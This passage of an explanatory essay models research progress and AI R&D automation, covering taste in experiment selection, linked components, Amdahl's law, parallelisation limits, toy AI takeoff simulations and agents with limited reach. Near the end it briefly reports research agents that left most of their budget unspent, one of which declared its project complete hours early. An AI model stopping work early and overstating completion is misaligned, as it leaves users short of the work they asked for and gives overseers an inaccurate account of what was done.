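Taste brings the gains forward but adds nothing to the total. The team with T = 10 gets 2.6 times as much as the blind team from its first tenth of experiments, and only a third as much from its second half. The blind team sees no decline until it runs out. (It differs from the team in the previous section, which had to find its improvements before it could use them.)

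This makes any historical record harder to interpret. The yield per experiment of the team with T = 10 halves by the time it has run 28% of the pool. Someone who compared its record with the blind team's might conclude that it had started with a much smaller pool, even though the pools were identical. Similarly, the productivity of chip research could have declined partly because engineers were good at choosing what to do first. That would not be especially good news for the future, because when the yield has halved, the remaining 72% of experiments hold only about 40% of the value.

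If the pool is much larger than the number of experiments anyone will run, depletion hardly matters. Three hundred experiments would use up 3% of the simulation's pool of 10,000, and over those experiments taste multiplies progress by an almost constant factor.

### Letting predictions rank the candidates

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) explain where the ranking comes from in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*. Their searcher wants a single success, such as a molecule that binds to a target protein. A predictive model, which may be a scientist's intuition or an AI system, gives each candidate a probability of success. Every test costs the same amount, c, and a success is worth 1. The searcher does best by testing candidates from most to least likely to succeed, and stopping at the first success or when the next candidate's probability is below c.

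If the ranked probabilities are q₁, q₂ and so on, the chance that the first z tests all fail is (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_z). This product determines the chance of a discovery, the expected number of tests and the expected profit. Agrawal and colleagues show that a better predictor makes innovation "better, faster, cheaper" if it lowers this product for every z up to a fixed maximum number of tests.

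Suppose a searcher judges by intuition that each of 100 candidates has a 2% chance of being good, and a test costs 1% of the prize. The searcher is willing to test them all, has an 87% chance of success and expects to run 43 tests. An AI system then identifies ten candidates with a 10% chance each, leaving the other 90 with 1.1% each, so the expected number of good candidates is unchanged. The chance of success is still 87%, but the expected number of tests falls to 26.

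If the cost of a test rises to 1.5% of the prize, the searcher without the AI system still tests everything if necessary, but the searcher with it gives up after the ten favourites because the others are no longer worth testing. The AI system then raises expected profit from 0.22 to 0.55 but lowers the chance of a discovery from 87% to 65%. Better predictions can therefore make research more profitable and still produce fewer discoveries per problem, although the money saved could go to other problems.

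Stopping at the first success also favors riskier candidates. If two candidates have the same expected value, it is better to test the one with the larger payoff and the smaller chance of success first, because a win ends the search early. A team that keeps and combines all its improvements doesn't have this reason to prefer the riskier candidate. Agrawal and colleagues also warn that better predictions may achieve little if laboratories can't test the candidates fast enough.

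### Measuring the taste of AI models

In many tests of taste, a language model picks the better of two research ideas. The answer can be objective because, as *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) points out, someone can carry out both ideas and compare the results. For a search model, we need to measure something slightly different, which is how much a judge gains by choosing from a longer list of ideas.

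A judge's accuracy at comparing two candidates can be roughly converted into the benefit of letting it choose from a longer list. If true values and the judge's estimates follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the judge picks the better of two random candidates with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. When it chooses from a longer list, its pick's average advantage over a random candidate is ρ times that of a perfect judge's pick. An accuracy of 60% implies a ρ of about 0.31, so the judge gets less than a third of the benefit of perfect selection. An accuracy of 77% implies a ρ of about 0.75.

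*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tests selection inside a working research agent. The agent improves machine-learning programs by repeatedly modifying its best one. For the test, it wrote 15 candidate modifications at each step, and a language model chose one to run. Selection raised the average score after 24 hours, across 20 tasks, from 0.684 to 0.711. The agent with selection matched the original agent's 24-hour score in about 15 hours. When the language model could also run short pilot experiments, the final score reached 0.729.

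Running all 15 candidates and keeping the best, without counting the extra time, gave 0.748. The judge without pilots captured about 42% of the available improvement, and the judge with pilots about 70%. In separate tests on pairs, individual frontier models chose correctly 65–67% of the time, or 79% with five minutes of pilot experiments, which the formula converts to a ρ of roughly 0.5 and 0.8. These values are closer to the 42% and 70% than one would expect from such a crude formula, since the two sets of tests used different models and tasks. The speed-up was about 1.6-fold, while perfect choice among 15 exponentially distributed candidates would multiply the value of each experiment by 3.3. Some of the shortfall is due to imperfect judgement, and some is probably because the candidates were variations on the same program.

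Experience seems to matter more than reasoning for predicting the results of experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gathered 2,653 records of real experiments on training and running AI models. They had language models predict the results of experiments the models had not seen. In one training environment, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 across 13 models. When the models were given records of earlier experiments in the same environment, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.90, so the worst model with records did better than the best without them. Raising one model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65.

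Wang and colleagues also measured the loss from picking three experiments out of 16 and missing the best one. In the same environment, a model without records lost about a fifth as much as random choice did, and a model with records lost about a twentieth as much. The advantage shrank in a longer search, where a searcher who keeps only the best find has several chances to make up for an early miss. Over eight rounds, with 16 new candidates and three selections in each, records from the same environment improved the best final result by 15.8%.

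Models do much worse when success is hard to measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed with that researcher's preference 60% of the time, and no other model was clearly better than chance. They estimate that experienced researchers would agree 77% of the time.

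The human figure is high partly because of how Baig and colleagues chose the pairs. Before discussing the proposals, and with no filter for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time on proposals answering the same question. The benchmark also measures agreement with people rather than whether the research would succeed, so a model with unusual but excellent taste would score badly. Extra reasoning did help Fable 5 on this benchmark, where it scored 48% at low effort.

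Coming up with good ideas is a different skill from judging them. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared their proposals with the papers that researchers published in 2026. On a measure of how well ideas matched, the proposals scored 18% as high against the human papers as those papers scored against one another. When experts reviewed the proposals without knowing where they came from, those that matched no human paper fared worst, which is evidence against the mismatches being good ideas that researchers had missed. Populations of proposals up to 17 times larger did not close the gap, which suggests that extra draws add little when they come from the wrong distribution. The models included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the best models may do better.

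The most favourable evidence comes from everyday research decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* examined 129 moments chosen because one of the company's researchers had taken a wrong turn. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged whether the researcher or an AI model had proposed the better next step. It picked Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and that of Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was strong, it picked the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

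### When taste goes out of date

The simulation gives each team a fixed T, but taste comes largely from experience, which becomes less relevant as the field advances and conditions differ more from those in which researchers learned what tends to work. A model could therefore let T rise as a team runs experiments and fall as the field advances.

One case in Wang and colleagues' data shows how this can happen. Based on similar experiments elsewhere, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's weights, would improve a small language model called Nanochat. The variant instead made Nanochat worse, by twice the predicted improvement. Most of the earlier experiments had shown gains, but Nanochat already used Muon. A language model given no experimental records predicted the decline almost exactly, presumably because it had learned enough about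 training to account for Nanochat's existing use of Muon.

Taste probably goes out of date faster in some fields than in others, and the rate affects how to model an AI agent. An agent that has learned its taste from papers and textbooks gets a large one-time boost. To keep that advantage as the field advances, it needs a steady supply of new experiments, which still take computing time.

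## Letting improvements depend on one another

So far, the team could find any improvement at any time, and the value of each one didn't depend on what else the team had found. Suppose instead that edits help only in pairs. For example, a new way of feeding data into the program might do nothing until somebody also rewrites the part that receives the data. The team discards edits that don't help, so it would discard the first half of every pair unless it tried both halves together. If it has a 1 in 100 chance of finding each half, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding both in the same attempt.

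### Parts that have to change together

McNerney and colleagues built this kind of dependence into Muth's random search. In their model, a design has n components, each with a cost, and changing any component also changes the costs of d − 1 others. Replacing a forklift with a conveyor belt, for example, affects whatever happens at both ends of the belt. On each attempt, the designer picks a component at random and draws new costs for it and everything that depends on it. The designer keeps all the changes if the total cost of these components falls, and otherwise rejects them all.

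Suppose new costs are again uniform between 0 and 1. The probability that d new costs add up to less than C, for C up to 1, is C^d/d!. With three linked components and a current total of 0.6, an attempt succeeds 3.6% of the time. Halving the total to 0.3 cuts the success rate by a factor of eight, to 0.45%.

As with a single component, a typical success lowers the cost by a fixed proportion, so the average rate of progress is proportional to the current cost times the chance of success:

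dC/dt = −K × C^(d+1),

where t is the number of attempts and K is a constant. The solution eventually falls as t^(−1/d). If good methods are scarcer, so that a single draw falls below c with a probability proportional to c^γ, the exponent becomes 1/(γd). The table takes γ = 1.

| Components that change together (d) | Attempts needed to halve the cost again | Cost after doubling the attempts |
|---|---|---|
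| 1 | 2 times as many | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times as many | 71% |
| 3 | 8 times as many | 79% |
| 5 | 32 times as many | 87% |
| 10 | 1,024 times as many | 93% |

Three linked components are therefore enough to produce the 80% curve seen in real factories, even if good methods are not unusually scarce. If efficiency is the inverse of cost and research is the number of attempts, the returns to research, r, are 1/(γd). The total number of components doesn't affect the exponent, although a design with more components takes longer to get past its slow start.

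Real designs are less regular, and some components have many more links than others. A component can improve whenever an attempt changes a group that includes it, so in the long run its pace depends on the smallest such group. The pace of the whole design depends on the bottleneck, which is the component whose smallest group is largest.

Suppose one component of a design, the bottleneck, can change only together with three others, while every other component belongs to some group of two that can change together. After a large number of attempts t, the bottleneck's cost falls as t^(−1/4) and the other components' costs fall as t^(−1/2). If the number of attempts then grows 10,000-fold, the bottleneck's cost falls by a factor of 10 and the other costs fall by a factor of 100. Eventually the bottleneck makes up nearly all of the total cost, so improving the other components barely reduces the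 total.

This produces long pauses, because the designer rarely finds four good costs at once. When that happens, the bottleneck's cost falls by about four-fifths on average. The other three costs usually rise at first, but attempts on smaller groups soon bring them down again. The total cost therefore falls in steps. McNerney and colleagues simulated such a design 50,000 times and found that individual histories varied widely. In a design where four components were equally slow, the jumps largely averaged out and progress was much steadier.

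A long pause may mean that one heavily linked component is holding up the rest. If so, redesigning the links may help more than making further attempts. With three components in a group instead of six, each halving multiplies the work needed by eight rather than 64.

Engineers already chart which parts of a product, such as a car's brake system, depend on one another, so the theory is testable. McNerney and colleagues proposed comparing such charts with historical rates of improvement, but they noted that γ is hard to measure separately. They also assumed that the dependencies never change and that designers learn nothing from earlier attempts. Someone who understands the design should do better, for instance by keeping a change that is harmless alone until they find the second change that makes it useful.

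### Improvements that come only after others

Some improvements can be found only after others. If the team's original ten edits form a chain, the team can look for each one only after finding the one before. With q still at 0.05 per week, each edit takes 20 weeks on average and all ten take 200, compared with 59 weeks when the team could find them in any order. If the edits form two separate chains of five, finding all ten takes about 125 weeks on average.

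The chain also removes diminishing returns. The team always has exactly one edit to look for, so the tenth takes no longer to find than the first, and then progress stops. Anyone who saw only the steady progress before that might conclude that the pool of edits was huge.

More effort would still speed up the chain, because q is a chance per unit of effort. But tests take time as well as effort. If testing an edit takes a week, a chain of ten edits takes at least ten weeks however many people work on it, while ten independent edits could all be tested in the same week. The *serial depth* of the work is the number of steps that have to follow one another.

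Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a sequence. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays as it was, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose AI makes 80% of research 50 times as fast and the other 20% stays at human speed. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 20 days for the human part and 1.6 for the AI part, so research as a whole is about 4.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would only raise the speedup to 5. Cutting the human part from 20% to 10% would raise it to about 8.5, so at this point automating another task helps far more than speeding up those that AI already does.

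Critics often use the formula to argue against forecasts of very fast AI progress, as the title of the essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* suggests. The strength of this objection depends on whether the slow share stays fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) analyses a growth model in which that share shrinks over time. If it shrinks too slowly, productivity on the automated tasks soars but overall growth still slows, because humans become the limiting factor. Researchers can also reorganise their work to use fewer slow steps, which the formula doesn't account for. Removing people altogether doesn't eliminate the delay, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time one generation of AI needs to produce the next could become arbitrarily short.

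### How much research can run in parallel

Many models use a single number, the *duplication exponent* λ, to represent how much effort is wasted when researchers work in parallel. Multiplying the number of researchers by m multiplies the amount of useful research by m^λ. No effort is wasted if λ = 1, but if λ = 0.4, 50 times as many researchers do only about five times as much useful research.

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland used such exponents in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), which compares three imaginary companies. Each can use the same total amount of computing, equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

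| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | median at a leading AI company | mixed, with some of the best | all among the world's best 100 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its year or less. By symmetry, AutomatedCorp should then be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times. Because researchers' work overlaps more as a company grows, they give AutomatedCorp a much larger increase in staff. Useful research slightly more than triples when staff grows from 800 to 4,000 with λ = 0.7, and also when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000 with λ = 0.3.

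The argument depends on that first guess, which one comment under the post disputed. Today's methods evolved for a very different ratio from SlowCorp's 625,000 chips per researcher. A company that had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions would have developed methods to suit them, and would presumably be less far behind. If so, the symmetry implies a smaller speed-up for AutomatedCorp.

Another commenter argued that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that the difficulty of managing the groups would grow faster than their number. The commenter thought a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a twentyfold one. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp's researchers would also be more capable and work 50 times as fast, so even a harsh λ of 0.4 would affect only the smaller part of their advantage.

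Another commenter complained that people were trading intuitions about the shape of technology. Faster workers would achieve little if technology is a deep, narrow tree, where most advances depend on earlier ones, but a lot if the tree is wide, with many ways around a slow step. The commenter proposed building toy models of such trees to see how the ratio of width to depth affects the speed-up. Greenblatt doubted that these models would add much to looking at how parallel AI research is now and at what economists typically find, though he thought they might help in studying the possibility that AI systems coordinate better than people do.

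A small tree shows what each side has right. Suppose 100 improvements form ten layers of ten. Each improvement takes one researcher a month, and nobody can start a layer until the previous one is complete. One researcher needs 100 months and ten researchers need ten, so λ looks like exactly 1. A hundred researchers also need ten months, so beyond ten people λ is 0. You couldn't see this limit in data from a team of ten, which is a good reason to draw the tree. But the width of ten is made up, and finding the real width takes the kind of observation that Greenblatt recommends. The tree also shows that working faster can help even when adding people doesn't. Ten researchers who worked and ran their tests 50 times as fast would finish in about six days.

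*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a milder version of the same effect. A growing population of AI researchers might first take on the tasks that are easiest to divide, so that each further group of researchers faces work that is harder to divide.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI, 2026), Trammell objects to any constant exponent. With λ = 0.4, about 600 billion times as many researchers could do a year's research in ten minutes. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, build and test changes over several rounds.

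He therefore adds a second quantity, parallelization technology, which is anything that lets people or machines divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples include software for running teams of AI agents and a simulator accurate enough to test many changes to a factory at once. The scarcer of the two, research inputs or parallelization technology, limits how much useful research gets done.

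Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. That could change if automation makes the number of researchers explode. The outcome would then depend on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with research inputs, the usual models still hold. If it lags behind research inputs but outpaces technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

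New copies of an AI agent can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately, so Trammell expects that automation could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies with the same biases tend to have the same ideas. Trammell says that hardly anyone has measured these limits, and he does not claim that they will delay an intelligence explosion. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and the same amount of time to work on it. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

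### Pools that grow during the search

A prerequisite delays an improvement that is already in the pool, but a discovery can also create new possibilities. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plants to breed new varieties. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas, from 45 pairs with ten ideas to 4,950 with a hundred.

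To put this into the basic model, let each find add m new improvements to the pool on average. When U improvements remain unfound, a little effort dx finds q × U × dx of them and adds m times as many. The unfound stock then shrinks at a rate of q(1 − m) instead of q. Starting from N₀ improvements, the average number found after effort x is

N₀ × (1 − e^(−q(1−m)x)) / (1 − m).

The formula does not apply when m = 1. In that case the number of unfound edits stays constant, so the team finds N₀ × q × x edits. The table uses the original ten edits and a finding rate of 0.05 per week.

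| Weeks | m = 0 (fixed pool) | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 60 | 9.5 | 15.5 | 30 | 41 |
| 200 | 10 | 19.9 | 100 | 319 |
| Eventually | 10 | 20 | no limit | no limit |

If m is below 1, there is still a ceiling, but it is higher. With m = 0.5, the team ends up with 20 improvements instead of ten, and compared with the start, its program runs 6.7 times as fast instead of 2.6. If m is 1 or more, the average search has no ceiling, and above 1 it accelerates, even though the searchers never get better. Ten weeks of data would not be enough to tell these cases apart, because luck alone moves the count in the fixed pool by about one and a half.

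The acceleration depends on the strong assumption that q stays the same as the pool grows. Most combinations are useless, like chicken ice cream, an example Jones credits to the economist George Akerlof. Suppose the team can test ten candidates a week and one candidate in 20 is good. It finds one improvement every two weeks whether it has 200 candidates or two million. The growing pool keeps the team from running out of improvements but doesn't help it find them any faster. Weitzman similarly concluded that the ultimate limit on growth lies less in generating new ideas than in turning an abundance of potential ideas into usable ones.

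Jones's recipe model, in which new ideas can become ingredients, gets more out of combination by having researchers evaluate ingredients instead of recipes. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes whose quality they know, so going from 20 ingredients to 21 adds about a million recipes. If recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, 2% more ingredients a year means 2% more productivity a year. This model has no ceiling either, but growth still stops being exponential if the number of evaluated ingredients stops growing exponentially. If researchers had to evaluate each recipe separately, Weitzman's limit would apply again.

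Some evidence suggests that combination matters in practice. Jones cites research by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the 1800s to more than three quarters in recent decades. That supports a growing pool, but we can't infer m from it because it counts only the combinations that worked.

Combination can also bring back the problem of linked components. *The Innovation-Complexity Trade-off* models advances that raise productivity but require more inputs, all of which have to work. If each input works 99% of the time, a product with ten inputs works 90% of the time and one with a hundred only 37%. Further combination raises growth only if the productivity gains outweigh the added risk of failure.

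### Two small simulations

Models with several kinds of dependence soon become too complicated to solve with algebra, so people turn to simulation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-authored AI 2027, wrote the program described earlier, in which a civilisation completes randomly generated research projects. Completing a project unlocks new types of task as well as speeding up old ones, so the model has both prerequisites and a widening set of possibilities. The user can also prevent some types of task from being improved, either permanently or until technology reaches a certain level.

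Kokotajlo saw progress stagnate only very early in a run, never after a period of steady growth. Amdahl's law had led him to expect an explosion once research had sped up almost every task, but growth exploded even when a substantial share of tasks could not be sped up. This is probably because some projects need none of the slow tasks and can go ahead at full speed, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs them.

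He had also expected progress to slow sharply when he removed the rule that let civilisation take on more projects as it advanced, but it still exploded in most cases. His main lesson was that an intelligence explosion seemed possible in principle even with a fixed number of scientists and a fixed budget. He hoped the model might also help estimate prior odds, for instance by showing that long exponential growth is more likely to speed up than to slow down. One reader objected that the model had no scale, so nobody could tell whether its projects would run out next year or in 100,000 years. The objection seems right, and it undermines the hope about odds more than the lesson about possibility, because a handful of runs can show that something is possible, but its odds depend on how likely the real world is to resemble the chosen settings.

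*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the blogger niplav, simulates an algorithm searching for better versions of itself. Each point on a grid stands for a possible algorithm, and its height is that algorithm's intelligence. The model sets the heights using a method for drawing artificial mountain ranges, so neighbouring points tend to have similar heights. At each step, the algorithm's resources grow by 0.1% and it moves to the highest adjacent point. It then searches a block of points around that one and jumps to the highest. The number of points in the block grows roughly as the square of the algorithm's intelligence.

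*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* reports one run on each of 14 grids, the largest with about 43 million points. Nine runs had sudden jumps after the first step. A jump happens when the block grows just large enough to include a much higher peak, and the jump then enlarges the block further. In one run, a single jump made the system about 16 times as intelligent. Jumps seemed to come later and be larger on bigger grids, but the run with the most dimensions had only two early, medium-sized jumps.

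The jumps depend on the shape of the landscape, which niplav regards as the model's biggest weakness. Real algorithms don't lie on a finite grid, and most of them would have no intelligence at all, while the model's artificial mountains have few very low points. The search is also crude because it keeps checking the same points. Cunningham's *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* explains why that matters. If every point is an independent random draw, a clever searcher can do little better than remember where it has looked, but if the landscape has a deeper pattern, it can use everything it has seen to predict distant points. An algorithm that only searches bigger blocks never uses such a pattern, however intelligent it is assumed to be.

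The author calls the post's conclusions "very haphazard" and thinks the code might be useful mainly in arguments about sudden jumps, since a sceptic could point to the exact rule that seemed wrong, change it and see whether the jumps disappeared. The author suggests one such change, drawing the heights from a lognormal distribution so that a few algorithms are far better than the rest.

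## Adding AI agents to the search

A search model can include an AI agent in three ways. The agent can make human researchers faster, replace them with cheaper copies, or search alone but find only part of the pool. The result depends heavily on which of these is used, and theory doesn't settle the choice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right formula for combining human and AI effort isn't obvious, because economists poorly understand how much extra intelligence helps and how humans and AI systems differ.

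This section measures effort in money so that humans and agents can be compared. One unit is the amount humans need to find 63% of the pool without agents, so q_H is 1.

### AI that makes researchers faster

The simplest way to add AI agents is to multiply the human finding rate by a number m. The share of the pool left is then e^(−m·q_H·x_H). If m is 2, the team reaches every level of progress for half the money. Kwa estimates a multiplier of this kind, with coding agents more than doubling what a researcher gets done.

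In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) works out how large m could be. (He is not the Jones of the recipe model.) He divides research into tasks, all of them necessary. Machines do some tasks and people do the rest, and the laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to maximize progress. One parameter sets how badly a slow task holds back the others. In his main examples, the tasks combine as a harmonic average, as in Amdahl's law.

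In that case, the best plan spends on each task in proportion to the square root of its unit cost, and progress per dollar is proportional to one over the square of the sum of those square roots. Suppose a third of the budget goes to tasks that AI performs, and AI becomes so good at them that their cost drops to zero. The sum then falls by a third, and progress becomes (3/2)², or 2.25, times as fast. Amdahl's law would give only 1.5. The other factor of 1.5 comes from the laboratory moving the money it spent on AI tasks to human ones.

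Most of this gain arrives long before AI is infinitely good. AI that is ten times as productive at its tasks gives a speed-up of 1.7, and AI that is a hundred times as productive gives 2.0. Having AI take over more tasks helps much more than making it better at the tasks it already does. The table shows the greatest possible speed-up, again with infinitely good AI.

| Share of today's human tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
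|---|---|
| none | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

These limits depend on how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technical fields, where the median estimate was close to the harmonic average. But that work measured the effect of varying the people on a team, and machines may behave differently. Jones also points out that a computer can invert a matrix in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is a good reason to doubt that AI with a narrow skill will transform a field. It is a weaker reason in AI research, where thinking and programming make up a much larger share of the tasks, and Jones says that a superintelligence could apparently multiply progress enormously in software design.

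The multiplier m applies to every improvement in the pool, so the speed-up lasts as long as the search does. At any given level of efficiency, the team is m times as fast as it would have been without AI. But it also reaches the harder improvements sooner, so its growth rate in any given year may be less than m times what it would have been. Jones therefore expects a surge in AI capabilities to have a larger effect at first than in the long run, at least in fields like chip-making where progress gets harder as it goes on.

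### AI that replaces researchers

Many models of very fast AI progress start at a later point, when an AI system can do everything a researcher does. Parker Whitfill, an economist at METR, describes the assumption that once training has made AI systems good enough, a company can use computing power to run systems that substitute perfectly for human researchers. The effective number of researchers is then the number of people plus the number of AI copies the company's computers can run.

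In the search model, the share of improvements left to find becomes e^(−q_H·x_H − q_A·x_A), where x_H and x_A are spending on people and AI, and q_H and q_A are how much searching a dollar buys from each. If q_H is 1 and q_A is 10, a dollar spent on AI buys ten times as much searching as a dollar spent on people, from the first improvement to the last, so the company has no reason to pay human searchers. Whitfill treats AI that only partly replaces researchers as a separate question.

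That partial case looks more like the agents of 2026. Some of them improve on the best human results without help, yet the companies that build them still employ researchers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a test in which agents received the research questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars and six days. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. They found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents had quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. Two papers are a small sample, but an agent that can start such a project and not finish it doesn't fit a model in which AI and human labour are interchangeable.

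### An agent with limited reach

Cunningham and Shetty designed their apple-picking model for AI agents. In the model, a robot picks apples but can't reach the top of the tree. An apple is "low" if the agent can find it, no matter how difficult that would be for a person.

Let k, the *reach*, be the share of the pool that the agent is able to find. An improvement within reach stays hidden only if both the humans and the agent miss it. The humans miss it with probability e^(−q_H·x_H) and the agent with probability e^(−q_A·x_A), so the chance that both do is the product. Only the humans can find an improvement beyond the agent's reach. Weighting the two groups by their size gives the share left:

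k·e^(−q_H·x_H − q_A·x_A) + (1 − k)·e^(−q_H·x_H).

Setting k to 1 gives the model with perfect copies, and setting it to 0 gives humans alone. For a case in between, suppose k is 0.6, q_A is 10 and q_H is 1, so the agent searches ten times as efficiently as people do but can find only 60% of the improvements.

| Total spend | Found by humans alone | Found by the agent alone | Found by the best mix |
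|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 38% | 38% |
| 0.26 | 23% | 56% | 56% |
| 0.50 | 39% | 60% | 65% |
| 0.92 | 60% | 60% | 77% |
| 1.84 | 84% | 60% | 91% |
| 3.00 | 95% | 60% | 97% |

The agent is far ahead of humans on a small budget, but it has made nearly all its progress by the time it has spent 0.5. Humans catch up at about 0.92 and keep improving. Cunningham and Shetty compare this to the tortoise and the hare.

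### When to stop paying the agent

The best mix in the table comes from asking, at each point, whether the next dollar would find more if it went to the agent or to people. The agent finds improvements at a rate of q_A times the share that is still hidden and within its reach. People find them at a rate of q_H times everything that is still hidden. Both expressions contain the factor e^(−q_H·x_H), which cancels, so the two rates are equal when

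k·(q_A − q_H)·e^(−q_A·x_A) = (1 − k)·q_H.

Solving for the agent's spend gives

x_A = (1/q_A) × ln[k·(q_A − q_H) / ((1 − k)·q_H)].

With the numbers above, this is 0.1 × ln(13.5), or about 0.26. The team should spend the first 0.26 of its budget on the agent and the rest on people. This amount is the same whether the budget is 1 or 100, and whether people have already worked on the problem for a week or a decade. If k × q_A is less than q_H, the team should spend nothing on the agent.

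At the switch, 44% of the pool is left. Humans alone would have spent about 0.81 to get that far, so the agent saves the team about 0.55.

Making the agent cheaper has a limited benefit. If q_A rises from 10 to 100, the agent replaces 0.91 of human spending instead of 0.81, and costs 0.05 instead of 0.26. The saving grows from 0.55 to 0.86, but it can never exceed 0.92, the amount humans would spend to find 60% of the pool. Raising k from 0.6 to 0.8 without changing the agent's finding rate increases the saving to 1.15. In a survey of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) cites evidence that newer models improve mainly in this second way, by completing tasks that earlier models could not complete at almost any price.

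### The expenditure horizon

The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which a human and an agent would each make the same progress on a problem. In the example, it is 0.92. METR (2026) proposed the measure for problems such as making a program run faster, where progress can be scored and both human and agent work can be priced. In the first test, which involved training a small language model, the estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

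For an agent that finds things quickly, the horizon is close to ln(1/(1 − k))/q_H, so it depends mostly on the agent's reach, k, which is the share of the pool it can find. The horizon is about 0.92/q_H when k is 60%, 2.3/q_H when k is 90% and 4.6/q_H when k is 99%. It is larger than the saving from using the agent, because a sensible team stops paying for the agent well before humans would have caught up. METR considers the saving somewhat closer to the agent's economic value, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

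The measure has no finite value if the agent beats people at every budget. In that case, METR suggests comparing what each would spend to reach the same score. The measure is also unstable when the human and agent curves rise at similar rates. If q_A is 2 in the example, the horizon is 0.41, and cutting q_A by a tenth halves it. The same cut to a q_A of 10 does not visibly change the horizon.

### Why a second run adds so little

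In the apple-picking model, a company that runs an agent ten times makes less than ten times the progress of a single run, because each later run searches what the earlier ones left behind. This is true even if the agent can do for $1,000 what would cost more with people.

Suppose two copies of a program are equally fast, and each has 40% of its possible improvements still hidden. People worked on the first copy, and an agent worked on the second until it could find no more improvements. The agent can reach 60% of the improvements still hidden in the first copy, but none of those in the second. Spending another 0.26 on the agent reduces the first copy's hidden share from 40% to 18% and does nothing for the second. People would make the same progress on either copy. A model that describes the state of research by a single number, such as efficiency, can't reproduce this difference because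 it treats the two copies as identical. Cunningham and Shetty's model needs two numbers, one for the low apples, which the agent can reach, and one for the high apples, which it can't.

For the same reason, an expenditure horizon depends on the starting point as well as the agent. In the model, it changes with earlier work by agents but not with earlier work by humans. After the agent in the example has spent its 0.26, a second agent like it has a horizon of zero.

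Two independent runs of an agent from the original starting point that each spend 0.13 would together find 56% of the pool if the team could merge their finds, the same as one run that spends 0.26. If the team keeps only the better run, it gets 44%. *Infrathon* (2026) tested this choice on real programs for training and running AI models. It gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 six tasks each, and compared one long run with the best of several short runs that used the same total computing time. The long run won nine of the 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems, where many separate improvements can add up. On single operations, the best of four short runs did about as well as the long run, as the best-so-far version of the search model would suggest for a problem with few separate parts.

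An agent's progress may also level off because the agent has stopped working. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that in the test with the two unpublished papers, both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) finds that restarting agents improves their results mostly because they then spend money they would otherwise have left. Anyone who estimates k from the point where an agent's progress levels off should first check that the agent was still working. For this reason, METR's test software prompted agents to continue.

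### Jump or lasting acceleration

Faster researchers or perfect copies would speed up the search for as long as it lasts. In the apple-picking model, each generation of agents instead causes a one-time drop in the share of apples left, after which people resume picking at their old rate.

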